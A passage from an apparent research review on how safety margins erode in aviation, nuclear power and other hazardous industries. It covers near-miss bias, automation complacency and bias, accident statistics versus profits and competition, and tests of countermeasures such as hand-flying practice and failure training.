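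Judgements like these could affect who gets promoted. Suppose a manager accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure on every project to save time. The manager still has about a 60 per cent chance of completing ten projects without a failure (0.95^10). Superiors who look only at results will conclude that most such managers do as well as their careful colleagues in less time.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it in conditions that might wreck its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on past wheel failures, but one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose to drive more often.

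A safe trip is some evidence of safety, so being a little bolder afterwards could be reasonable. But the evidence is usually slight. If engineers have records of 100 similar trips with 10 failures, three more safe trips lower the estimated failure rate from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation but concluded that the cause was something else. People who knew of near misses felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

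This finding makes drift harder to detect by asking managers how large a risk is, because they may keep quoting the engineers' figure while worrying about it less. One of NASA's booster managers described the last Challenger launch as carrying essentially the same risk as earlier flights. His description is consistent with that pattern, although he gave it after the disaster.

### Learning about rare accidents from experience

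The rover's drivers had written failure data, but people often have to learn how dangerous a job is by doing it. The psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues have long compared learning about risks from written information with learning about them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, reports a well-known experiment in which 100 students in Israel chose between two gambles in a series of problems. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

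| Choice offered (points) | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| A 20% chance of winning 4, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
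| A 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice in the top row resembles deciding whether to take a safety precaution, because it is between a small certain loss and an unlikely large one. The certain loss is slightly smaller than the average loss from taking the risk. Most students who had read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most who had learned by sampling took the risk. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but all the differences except that in the fifth row were statistically significant, and all six were in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted. Students who learned by sampling chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted.

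The students had barely seen the rare outcomes, which explains much of their behaviour. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times each. Seven presses will miss an outcome with a 10 per cent chance almost half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Across the six problems, 78 per cent of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. When that outcome was bad, those students chose the risky button 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent among students who had seen it at least as often as its odds implied. So most of the students were reasoning sensibly from too few presses.

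Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, showed that people still take bad risks when they have plenty of information. In their experiments, people chose among three buttons for 100 rounds, and after each round they saw what all three would have paid. One version offered these options:

- a safe button that always paid 1.35 points;
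- a fairly risky button that paid 1.2 points in most rounds but lost 20 points in 3 per cent of them;
- a dangerous button that paid 1.5 points in most rounds but lost 20 points in 6 per cent of them.

The dangerous button gave an average of only 0.21 points a round, less than a sixth of the safe button's average. Yet people chose it 57 per cent of the time in the first 25 rounds. It gave the most points in 94 per cent of rounds, so anyone who judged by a few remembered rounds would usually have thought it the best.

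The middle button gave 1.2 points after a charge of 0.8, which the experimenters had added to discourage people from using it. With a charge of only 0.4, the middle button gave more points than the dangerous one in ordinary rounds, and people chose the dangerous one 10 per cent of the time at first and 4 per cent later. A similar experiment with 85 online participants had also found more accidents under the higher charge. In a workplace, a heavy penalty for a mildly risky shortcut might push staff towards a more dangerous one that carries no penalty.

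People became more careful as the rounds went on, which is the opposite of drift. After the first 25 rounds, their use of the dangerous button fell from 57 to 33 per cent. But they were seeing about six accidents in every 100 rounds, whichever button they chose. Staff at a plant that has a serious accident once in several decades don't get this feedback, so their early underestimate of the danger may last a whole career.

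Telling people the odds only partly solves the problem. Erev and Marx, in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, describe an experiment in which participants read that they could take 2 points for certain or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 101 points and a 99 per cent chance of 1 point. The two options are worth the same on average. In the first five rounds, 55 per cent took the gamble. Once they began to see results, the share fell to 41 per cent, although the results added nothing to what they had already read. The rare outcome here was a win, but the same loss of interest in an unlikely accident would make people less careful.

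One finding limits what this research can explain. In *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* (2014), people gave rare events too little weight when deciding during a task, but not when planning ahead. A mechanic who skips part of a greasing job at night is deciding during a task, but the managers and officials who lengthened Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals were planning ahead, so their choices probably need another explanation, such as the missing records of wear.

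### Missing what the machine misses

People who supervise a machine also learn from experience, mostly that the machine works. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) credits Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh with publishing, in 1993, the first empirical evidence of automation complacency.

In one experiment, people who were not pilots worked on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The participants had to catch any faults the system missed. For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for another it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Over four half-hour sessions, the constant-reliability group caught only about a third of the faults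 the system missed, while the other group caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

When people watched the gauges without any automatic help, they caught over 70 per cent of the faults, so the system did make them worse at checking. But the effect disappeared when supervising the system was their only task. Apparently, they had been giving their attention to the two tasks they had to do themselves.

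Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, draw the same conclusion from later research. Eye-tracking studies have found that people who miss a machine's errors look less at the part of the screen that would reveal them. Two teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate the problem.

Merritt and colleagues also note that shifting attention away from a reliable machine can be rational. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable version of the system caught seven faults in eight. If a person catches a third of the rest, the two together catch about 92 per cent, compared with a little over 70 per cent for a person alone. The plant could still be less safe if the machine handles every minor fault but misses the rare serious one.

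The length of the wait between interventions may matter too. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers watch a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each change it made was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer gaps. The sample is very small, and the gaps were much shorter than the months or years that may separate real failures.

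People do not always make good use of the attention that automation frees. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew an airport approach in a simulator and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. When more was automated and they had nothing to do, their thoughts wandered more often to matters unrelated to the flight. By contrast, the pilots in Bainbridge's example, who planned more when they used an autopilot, were dealing with emergencies and had plenty to think about.

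### Acting on a false alarm

Automation bias means following an automated cue over other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine gave no cue. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots for it in a simplified cockpit simulator. The automation sometimes failed, without warning, to carry out an instruction such as a change of altitude. The instruments showed these failures, but the pilots missed a little over half of them. Later, a message announced an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and many afterwards remembered a confirming sign that the simulator had never displayed.

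The experiment with pilots had no comparison group flying without automation, so it cannot show how many of these errors the automation caused. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999, included a comparison group. Eighty students monitored a set of gauges, and half of the students had a computer that pointed out events. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the computer gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

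In a later study, Mosier and Skitka's group found that crews of two professional pilots were still prone to the same errors. This weakens the case for using a second pilot as a check on the automation. Two people who read the same message may both believe it, much as the three alarms at Buncefield all relied on one gauge.

Reports from real flights seem to support the simulator results, but only weakly. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier's group examined incidents of suspected over-reliance on automation in a NASA database and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 per cent of them. Someone reading a report is likely to suspect over-reliance because the crew failed to notice something, so the two judgements are hardly independent.

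### The trade-off as machines do more

If automation makes people worse at catching its failures, the effect should grow as the machine takes on more of the task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, though the fall in workload was less consistent. But people also became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

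The harm was most likely to appear when machines chose what to do as well as gathering and analysing information. Machines that only gathered and analysed information did less damage to people's later performance. People who still have to choose must work out what the information means, so they keep some of the knowledge they need to take over. The analysis dealt mainly with the direction and statistical reliability of the effects, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

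Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured the delay on one task. They trained 204 students to do a simplified version of air traffic control, in which they had to spot pairs of aircraft that would pass too close and send one of them higher. The students then worked for three half-hour sessions with one of two kinds of help:

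| | Lower degree of automation | Higher degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths | Found conflicts and resolved them |
| What the student did | Decided which pairs would conflict and moved one aircraft | Watched for conflicts the system had missed |
| Conflicts the system dealt with correctly | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Conflicts it missed | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

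Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict that the system had missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation of five. Twelve seconds would also have mattered on Air France Flight 447, where the aircraft left its safe range of flight within a minute. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they eventually resolved.

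Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled the routine conflicts, so the experiment covers only half of the trade-off. Students who had to decide for themselves raised more false alarms, and in real traffic, unnecessary altitude changes carry their own risks.

The results also complicate the idea that too much trust causes complacency. Students rated their state of mind every three minutes, and they were more likely to catch a missed conflict after their trust in the system had risen above their own average. The study did not reproduce the same group's earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students' trust may have risen as they learned to predict what the system would get right. Each point of workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, made them about 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed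 conflict. This fits the 1993 finding that people neglected the machine when they had other work to do.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and reported in 2020 that they had not found it. This exception matters because the theory is meant to apply to such professionals. People who know a plant well may understand its condition from many sources besides the automated task, while a student watching one simple display has no other sources to use.

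### What airline pilots forget

The students had practised their task for about an hour, so they had little skill to lose. In a 2014 study of skill loss, Casner, Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual situations with varying amounts of automation. The researchers separately scored hand-flying, which consists of scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, and the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument has failed.

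The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking tasks. Bainbridge had expected both physical control and rarely used knowledge to deteriorate, so the results support only half of her prediction. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying tended to do worse at the thinking tasks. If that link is causal, a pilot who follows what the autopilot is doing may keep these thinking skills without flying by hand.

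However, the researchers tested each pilot at only one point in a career and had no earlier scores to compare, so they could not measure skill loss. The results are consistent with such a loss, but these pilots may always have found it harder to work out a position without a map than to hold a heading.

Other evidence suggests that hand-flying does deteriorate. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a test in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. The two studies are compatible if lack of practice makes control less precise but not unsafe. However, pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

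More practice at holding an aircraft steady would have addressed only part of the problem on Flight 447, where neither co-pilot recognised the stall.

### From a short task to a working life

The most common objection to this research, that it relies on students, is only partly justified. NASA staff rated near misses the same way students did, airline pilots believed a false fire warning, and Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices. Professional knowledge does not seem to remove these effects, though the results from the nuclear operators suggest that it may sometimes reduce them.

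Long experience may not protect people from underestimating rare accidents either. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* discusses physicians, who may have treated thousands of patients and still base decisions on a small sample of recent or memorable ones. This argument rests on theory and laboratory results, not on measurements of how physicians decide.

A bigger difference between the laboratory and real work is how often the machine fails. Griffiths and colleagues' system failed six times in 90 minutes, because an experiment in which nothing fails would produce no data. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours. People who see a failure every 15 minutes have a good reason to keep checking, so people may check a machine that almost never fails even less than these experiments suggest. The experiments may also overstate the harm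 from not checking, since such a machine would fail so rarely.

Incentives differ as well, and it is harder to say which group they make more attentive. Fear of causing a collision should make a controller more attentive than a student, who loses a few dollars at most for missing a conflict. But the controller has to concentrate over a 30-year career rather than a single afternoon, while working shifts, answering to a supervisor and paying a mortgage.

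None of these studies followed the same people for years. They can show that attention shifts within half an hour and that a belief about risk forms within a few dozen trials, but not whether these changes continue, level off or reverse over years. In Yakobi and colleagues' experiments, which ran long enough to show a trend, people became more careful.

### From one person to an organisation

All these experiments tested individuals or small crews, and the experimenters decided how many people would check the machine and how often. No participant could cancel an inspection, leave a post vacant or persuade a regulator to accept a longer interval between inspections. The results are therefore evidence about how well people do assigned checks, but they do not show that an organisation will stop assigning them.

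An organisation could guard against rare events better than its individual members. It can write down the odds, because people who read the odds took the precaution more often than people who relied on experience. It can plan ahead, which seems to reduce the neglect of rare events. It can also pool experience. If a dangerous fault affects one reactor in 100 each year, a manager with ten years at one reactor has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it. Someone with the records of 95 reactors over the same ten years would expect to find nine or ten cases.

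Pooling records helps only if somebody studies them and acts on them. The FAA had pooled data on thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport but did not move the helicopter route. An organisation can also do worse than its members if it promotes managers whose gambles have paid off, or if each department assumes that another is doing the checking.

Design World describes an organisation-level study of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. When NASA's leaders emphasised the importance of a project and of safety, the organisation more often recognised near misses as near misses rather than successes. The study compared periods rather than assigning leaders at random, and leaders may stress safety when staff are already worried. Still, it suggests that the tendency Dillon and Tinsley found in individuals can change when people work together.

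Researchers could test the link with automation directly by giving teams a simulated plant and a budget, assigning some teams a more reliable machine, and recording how many inspectors each team kept.

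## Operating records: whether accidents rise with automation and cost pressure

Airlines offer the best test of whether automation raises the risk of accidents. They have automated their cockpits in stages since the 1950s, they operate tens of millions of flights a year, and crashes are hard to hide. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously, when they should have risen if pilots' poorer checking and understanding had outweighed the benefits of automation.

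### Airliners since the 1950s

In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026), the manufacturer divides Western-built jet airliners into four generations by their technology:

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight systems | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
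| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, with software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (to 2025) |

Over the past decade, about one flight in 7 million on a third-generation jet had a fatal accident, compared with one in 25 million on a fourth-generation jet. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers a slightly different set of aircraft and shows the same trend. The fatal accident rate it gives for 2016 to 2025 was 60 per cent lower than in the decade before, although departures rose by 22 per cent.

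Fatal accident counts vary too much from year to year for a single year to show a trend. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024. If the long-run average were three a year, a year with none would still occur by chance about once in twenty years.

Both manufacturers left out the deadliest crash of 2025. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost engine thrust just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June and crashed, killing 260 people. Both companies exclude unclassified accidents, and investigators had not established the cause of this one. IATA, the airlines' trade body, does count the crash. According to its figures, reported in newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), deaths rose from 244 to 394 even though the overall accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights.

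Airbus also places the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes involving MCAS count towards that generation's accident rate. Neither choice changes the ranking. Generations 3 and 4 each made very roughly 150 million flights in the decade. If the MAX crashes and Air India 171 were all counted in generation 4, its rate would be about 0.06, roughly half the 0.13 that would remain for generation 3.

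Regulation and training also improved over the same decades, and Airbus credits them as well as technology. In the 1980s, airlines widely adopted crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share information and challenge each other, and they later introduced formal systems for managing safety. Comparing two generations of aircraft within one decade removes much of the effect of these changes, because both fly under the same regulators and air traffic controllers.

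The comparison does not control for the aircraft's age or use. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation jets. Two were cargo aircraft, which Boeing lists as 32 and 34 years old, and the third was the regional jet in the Potomac collision. A more automated cockpit would probably not have saved the regional jet. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

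Particular kinds of accident became rarer on the aircraft equipped to prevent them, which is stronger evidence that automation helped. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent less frequent in generation 3 than in generation 2. Generation 3 jets had navigation displays and a system that warns of nearby terrain. Fatal losses of control were 91 per cent less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* shows none for generation 4 in the last decade.

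The figure for losses of control makes automation look somewhat safer than it is. Airbus excludes accidents that resulted mainly from a system failure, so a crash caused by faulty automation could be counted in another category. Air France flight 447, also operated with a fourth-generation aircraft, lost control in 2009 after the aircraft's protections had switched off.

Airline records are therefore strong evidence against the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. They provide much less evidence about how well people check and understand automated systems, which accident statistics do not measure. Pilots may well have lost some skills while automation removed even more of the situations in which they needed them.

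### Airline profits

Cost pressure needs its own test, because a company short of money may automate and cut its checks at the same time. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances and accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modelled each airline's accidents in a given year as:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's operating margin + other factors)

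The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits. The other factors included flight length and the calendar year, which accounts for changes in technology and regulation that affected every airline.

She estimated *b* at −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95 per cent range runs from about 14 per cent fewer accidents to very slightly more, so this estimate alone does not rule out chance.

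The link became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the safe flights. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

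Rose found no increase in accidents after 1978, when the United States deregulated airline competition. An industry can therefore become more competitive without becoming less safe, even if individual airlines take more risk when their profits fall.

A later study complicates her result. Peter Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to his university, BYU, that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident was 7 per cent lower for every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction.

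Rose used an equation in which accidents can only rise or only fall as profits increase, so she could not have found this pattern. A possible explanation is that an airline just short of its target can reach it with a few small savings, while one far below it cannot. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet a target. If he is right, the danger is greatest when the savings look trivial, which is close to Dekker's account of drift. But neither study measured maintenance or inspections, so this explanation remains a guess.

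### Nuclear plants under competition

From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept, so anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as a new NRC rule, would cancel out.

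Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Workers also received less radiation, while the plants produced considerably more electricity.

In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) attributes this to the cost of shutdowns. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a large profit every day it is idle. Utilities with regulated prices could recover their costs from customers, so they had less reason to worry about shutdowns. Competition therefore partly aligned owners' financial interests with public safety.

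Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, using initiating events as the measure. After correcting what they considered errors in method and data, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is therefore disputed, but neither side found that safety had got worse.

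This fits poorly with the simplest version of Rasmussen's theory, in which competition pushes practice towards danger. However, Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold if regulation became less strict. The NRC's current cuts to inspections could test this. Hausman also expects the incentive to operate safely to weaken at a plant that is about to close, because its owner has no future profits to protect.

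The cost of shutdowns can also make an owner less careful. At Davis-Besse, that cost gave FirstEnergy a reason to postpone an inspection and staff a reason to hurry the cleaning of the reactor lid. Acid ate through the steel while the plant kept running, so the count of initiating events could have been low throughout. Hausman acknowledges that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so she had to assume it rises and falls with the lesser events.

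Surveys of staff might reveal problems earlier. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and two colleagues published an analysis of an INPO survey of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites. Plants whose staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to perform better on several measures, but the correlations were modest. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, but even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9 per cent of the variation between plants. Causation could also run the other way, since staff may rate their plant's culture lower after a bad year.

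### When people stop reporting

A fall in reported problems indicates improvement only if people report as readily as before. In the shuttle study that Sedlar and colleagues describe, Robin Dillon's group attributed the fall in logged anomalies before both disasters to people treating some faults as normal. The counts alone are not enough to confirm this explanation. Suppose each early mission had 20 faults and staff logged 18. If they later logged nine, engineers may have fixed half the faults, or staff may have stopped logging half the faults they would once have logged. To find out which, somebody would have to reinspect the returned shuttles using the original definition of an anomaly.

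Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarises a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley that covers 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. Airlines treated some categories as harmless, including faulty cockpit displays and false alarms. They may therefore be slowest to learn from the new kinds of failure that automation introduces.

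Even a precise count of near misses can be hard to interpret. The three researchers cite a month of surveillance data from four airports, where equipment recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
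| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. By these counts, Atlanta's rate is about 11 per cent below Minneapolis's, although Georgetown University reports it as 31 per cent higher. No aircraft collided on the taxiways at any of the four airports that month. The researchers ask whether frequent close passes indicate danger or skill at working close together, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

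Injury figures cause a similar problem. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that a company can reduce its minor injuries almost to zero and still have a major disaster. Their main examples are BP's disaster at Texas City, which happened while the company's injury rate was improving, and the 2010 blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people after six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries.

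Dekker and Pitzer also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which fewer reported incidents correlated with more deaths (r = −0.82). Another study found that passengers' risk of death was higher on airlines that reported fewer incidents. Dekker and Pitzer think that bonuses and contracts tied to low incident numbers lead people to suppress bad news. The US Government Accountability Office found some expert support for this, but little research.

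Macondo and Texas City are accident cases, so they show only that low injury rates and disasters can coexist. The correlations draw on more cases, but they do not show that reporting fewer incidents causes deaths. Rose found a related pattern among large airlines, where higher profits went with more reported incidents. Perhaps the more profitable airlines kept better records. Events that are hard to omit, such as reactor shutdowns, are more reliable for comparisons than events that somebody has to choose to report.

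### Rare disasters and growing risk

Counting fatal accidents gives a small accident the same weight as a large one. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, with 1,115 deaths on board. The two 737 MAX crashes were 6 per cent of these accidents but caused 346 of the deaths, or 31 per cent. A design error in software is present in every aircraft that runs that software, so automation could make accidents rarer on average while making a few failures more widespread.

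Aviation has enough flights for researchers to measure ordinary fatal accidents, but nuclear power has far less data. Suppose the chance of a meltdown was one in 10,000 per reactor each year, and analysts think it is as likely to have recently tripled as to have stayed the same. With 95 reactors, the probability of ten years without a meltdown is 91 per cent at the old rate and 75 per cent at the tripled rate. After ten such years, the analysts should still put the chance that the rate has tripled at 45 per cent. They would need about 155 years without a meltdown in total to bring that down to 5 per cent.

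The quiet decade is slight evidence against the tripled rate, so it cannot also be a sign that danger is building. A claim that risk is growing needs other evidence, such as backup equipment failing its tests more often or managers postponing more inspections. Airlines collect some evidence of this kind by sending observers to watch crews on ordinary flights.

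## Tests of the countermeasures

Hazardous industries use a dozen or so remedies against drift, including cockpit observers. Some maintain people's skill at taking over from a machine. Others show how much safety margin is left, or give somebody the power to stop the work. Few have good evidence behind them, though all sound sensible, and cost pressure can weaken a remedy as easily as the operation it protects.

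### Practice at flying by hand

Pilots who rarely fly by hand could keep the skill by doing it more often. The FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage this on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides each time, after weighing the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition. The guidance also warns against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

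What pilots practise matters as well as how much. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, found that pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires than with controlling the aircraft. A pilot who hand-flies an approach with the map and steering cues still on the screen is mostly practising control. The FAA therefore suggests switching off different combinations of aids. It also suggests surprise exercises, because pilots can rehearse the standard ones. In one example, the pilot flies a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without steering cues, automatic thrust or guidance from a controller. US airlines must also train pilots to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, which happened to the crew of Air France flight 447.

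*Flying the Needles* (2016) still provides the best evidence for regular practice, a difference in precision between short-haul and long-haul pilots, but it did not compare airlines with different hand-flying policies.

A voluntary policy also relies on pilots to notice that they need practice. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Pilots usually have a good reason to leave the autopilot on, such as darkness, traffic or a tired colleague, so a captain could decide reasonably on every flight and still get almost no practice in a year.

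The FAA issued the new guidance in 2022, 26 years after an FAA team reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and nine years after a joint working group asked for the guidance. Those nine years are within the six to ten that Rasmussen allowed for detailed rules.

### Training with a machine that fails

Hand-flying does not teach people to check a machine while it is working. Trainers can try to teach that by making the machine fail during training.

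Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* tested whether people are more likely to notice an automated aid's failures if they have seen it fail in training. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with a computer aid that raised the alarm when something broke and named the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the missed fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults before.

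When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost closed (22 against 18 per cent). The first group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, but in a chemical plant that first failure might cause an accident.

The lesson was also narrow. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Trainers therefore need to know how a machine can fail, so this training is a weak defence against failures nobody has thought of.

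A larger experiment found that seeing one wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to accept another. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar task. Nine of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had also seen one at the start. The second group also checked slightly more of the relevant data throughout the roughly two-hour session (97 against 92 per cent).

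Two results of that experiment complicate the theory of complacency. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were not measurably more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. Five of the 11 students who accepted it had opened all the data they needed to reject it, so a supervisor who counted their checks would have found nothing wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in.

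*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since some trained students still made the errors. How long the benefit lasts is unknown. After the aid failed early in the session, students' trust in it began to recover before the session ended, and Reichenbach and colleagues did not retest them weeks later. An organisation that adopted this training would probably have to repeat it.

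### Handing the task back

Another way to keep people attentive is to return the automated task to them for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same kinds of task as the 1993 experiment on complacency. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing failures of the automated engine monitor. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had not been given the task back.

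Returning the task to everyone worked as well as returning it only to people who had been missing failures. But the sessions ended about 40 minutes after the machine resumed the task, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit of ten minutes of practice lasts a shift or a month.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies in which people and machines exchanged tasks during the work. The average benefit on measures related to safety, such as noticing critical events, was about 0.3 standard deviations. This means a typical person working with such a system would do better than about 62 per cent of people without one. The range of uncertainty runs from almost no benefit to nearly twice the average.

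The analysis only partly tests the remedy, because many of these systems take work away from overloaded people instead of giving it back to idle people. None of the studies measured long-term skill. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards, and in one of those, people who had used the flexible system performed slightly worse.

Poor timing can also make the countermeasure less effective. A system that takes over whenever someone makes a mistake can feel like a reprimand, and Johnson found that this design had smaller and less consistent benefits. A plant manager would have another reason to let periods of manual control lapse, since each one gives up some of the efficiency the company bought the machine for.

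### Planted images in baggage screening

Weapons almost never appear in airport screening, which makes them easier to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets, and looked at fewer of the objects in each image, when 2 per cent of images contained a target than when half did.

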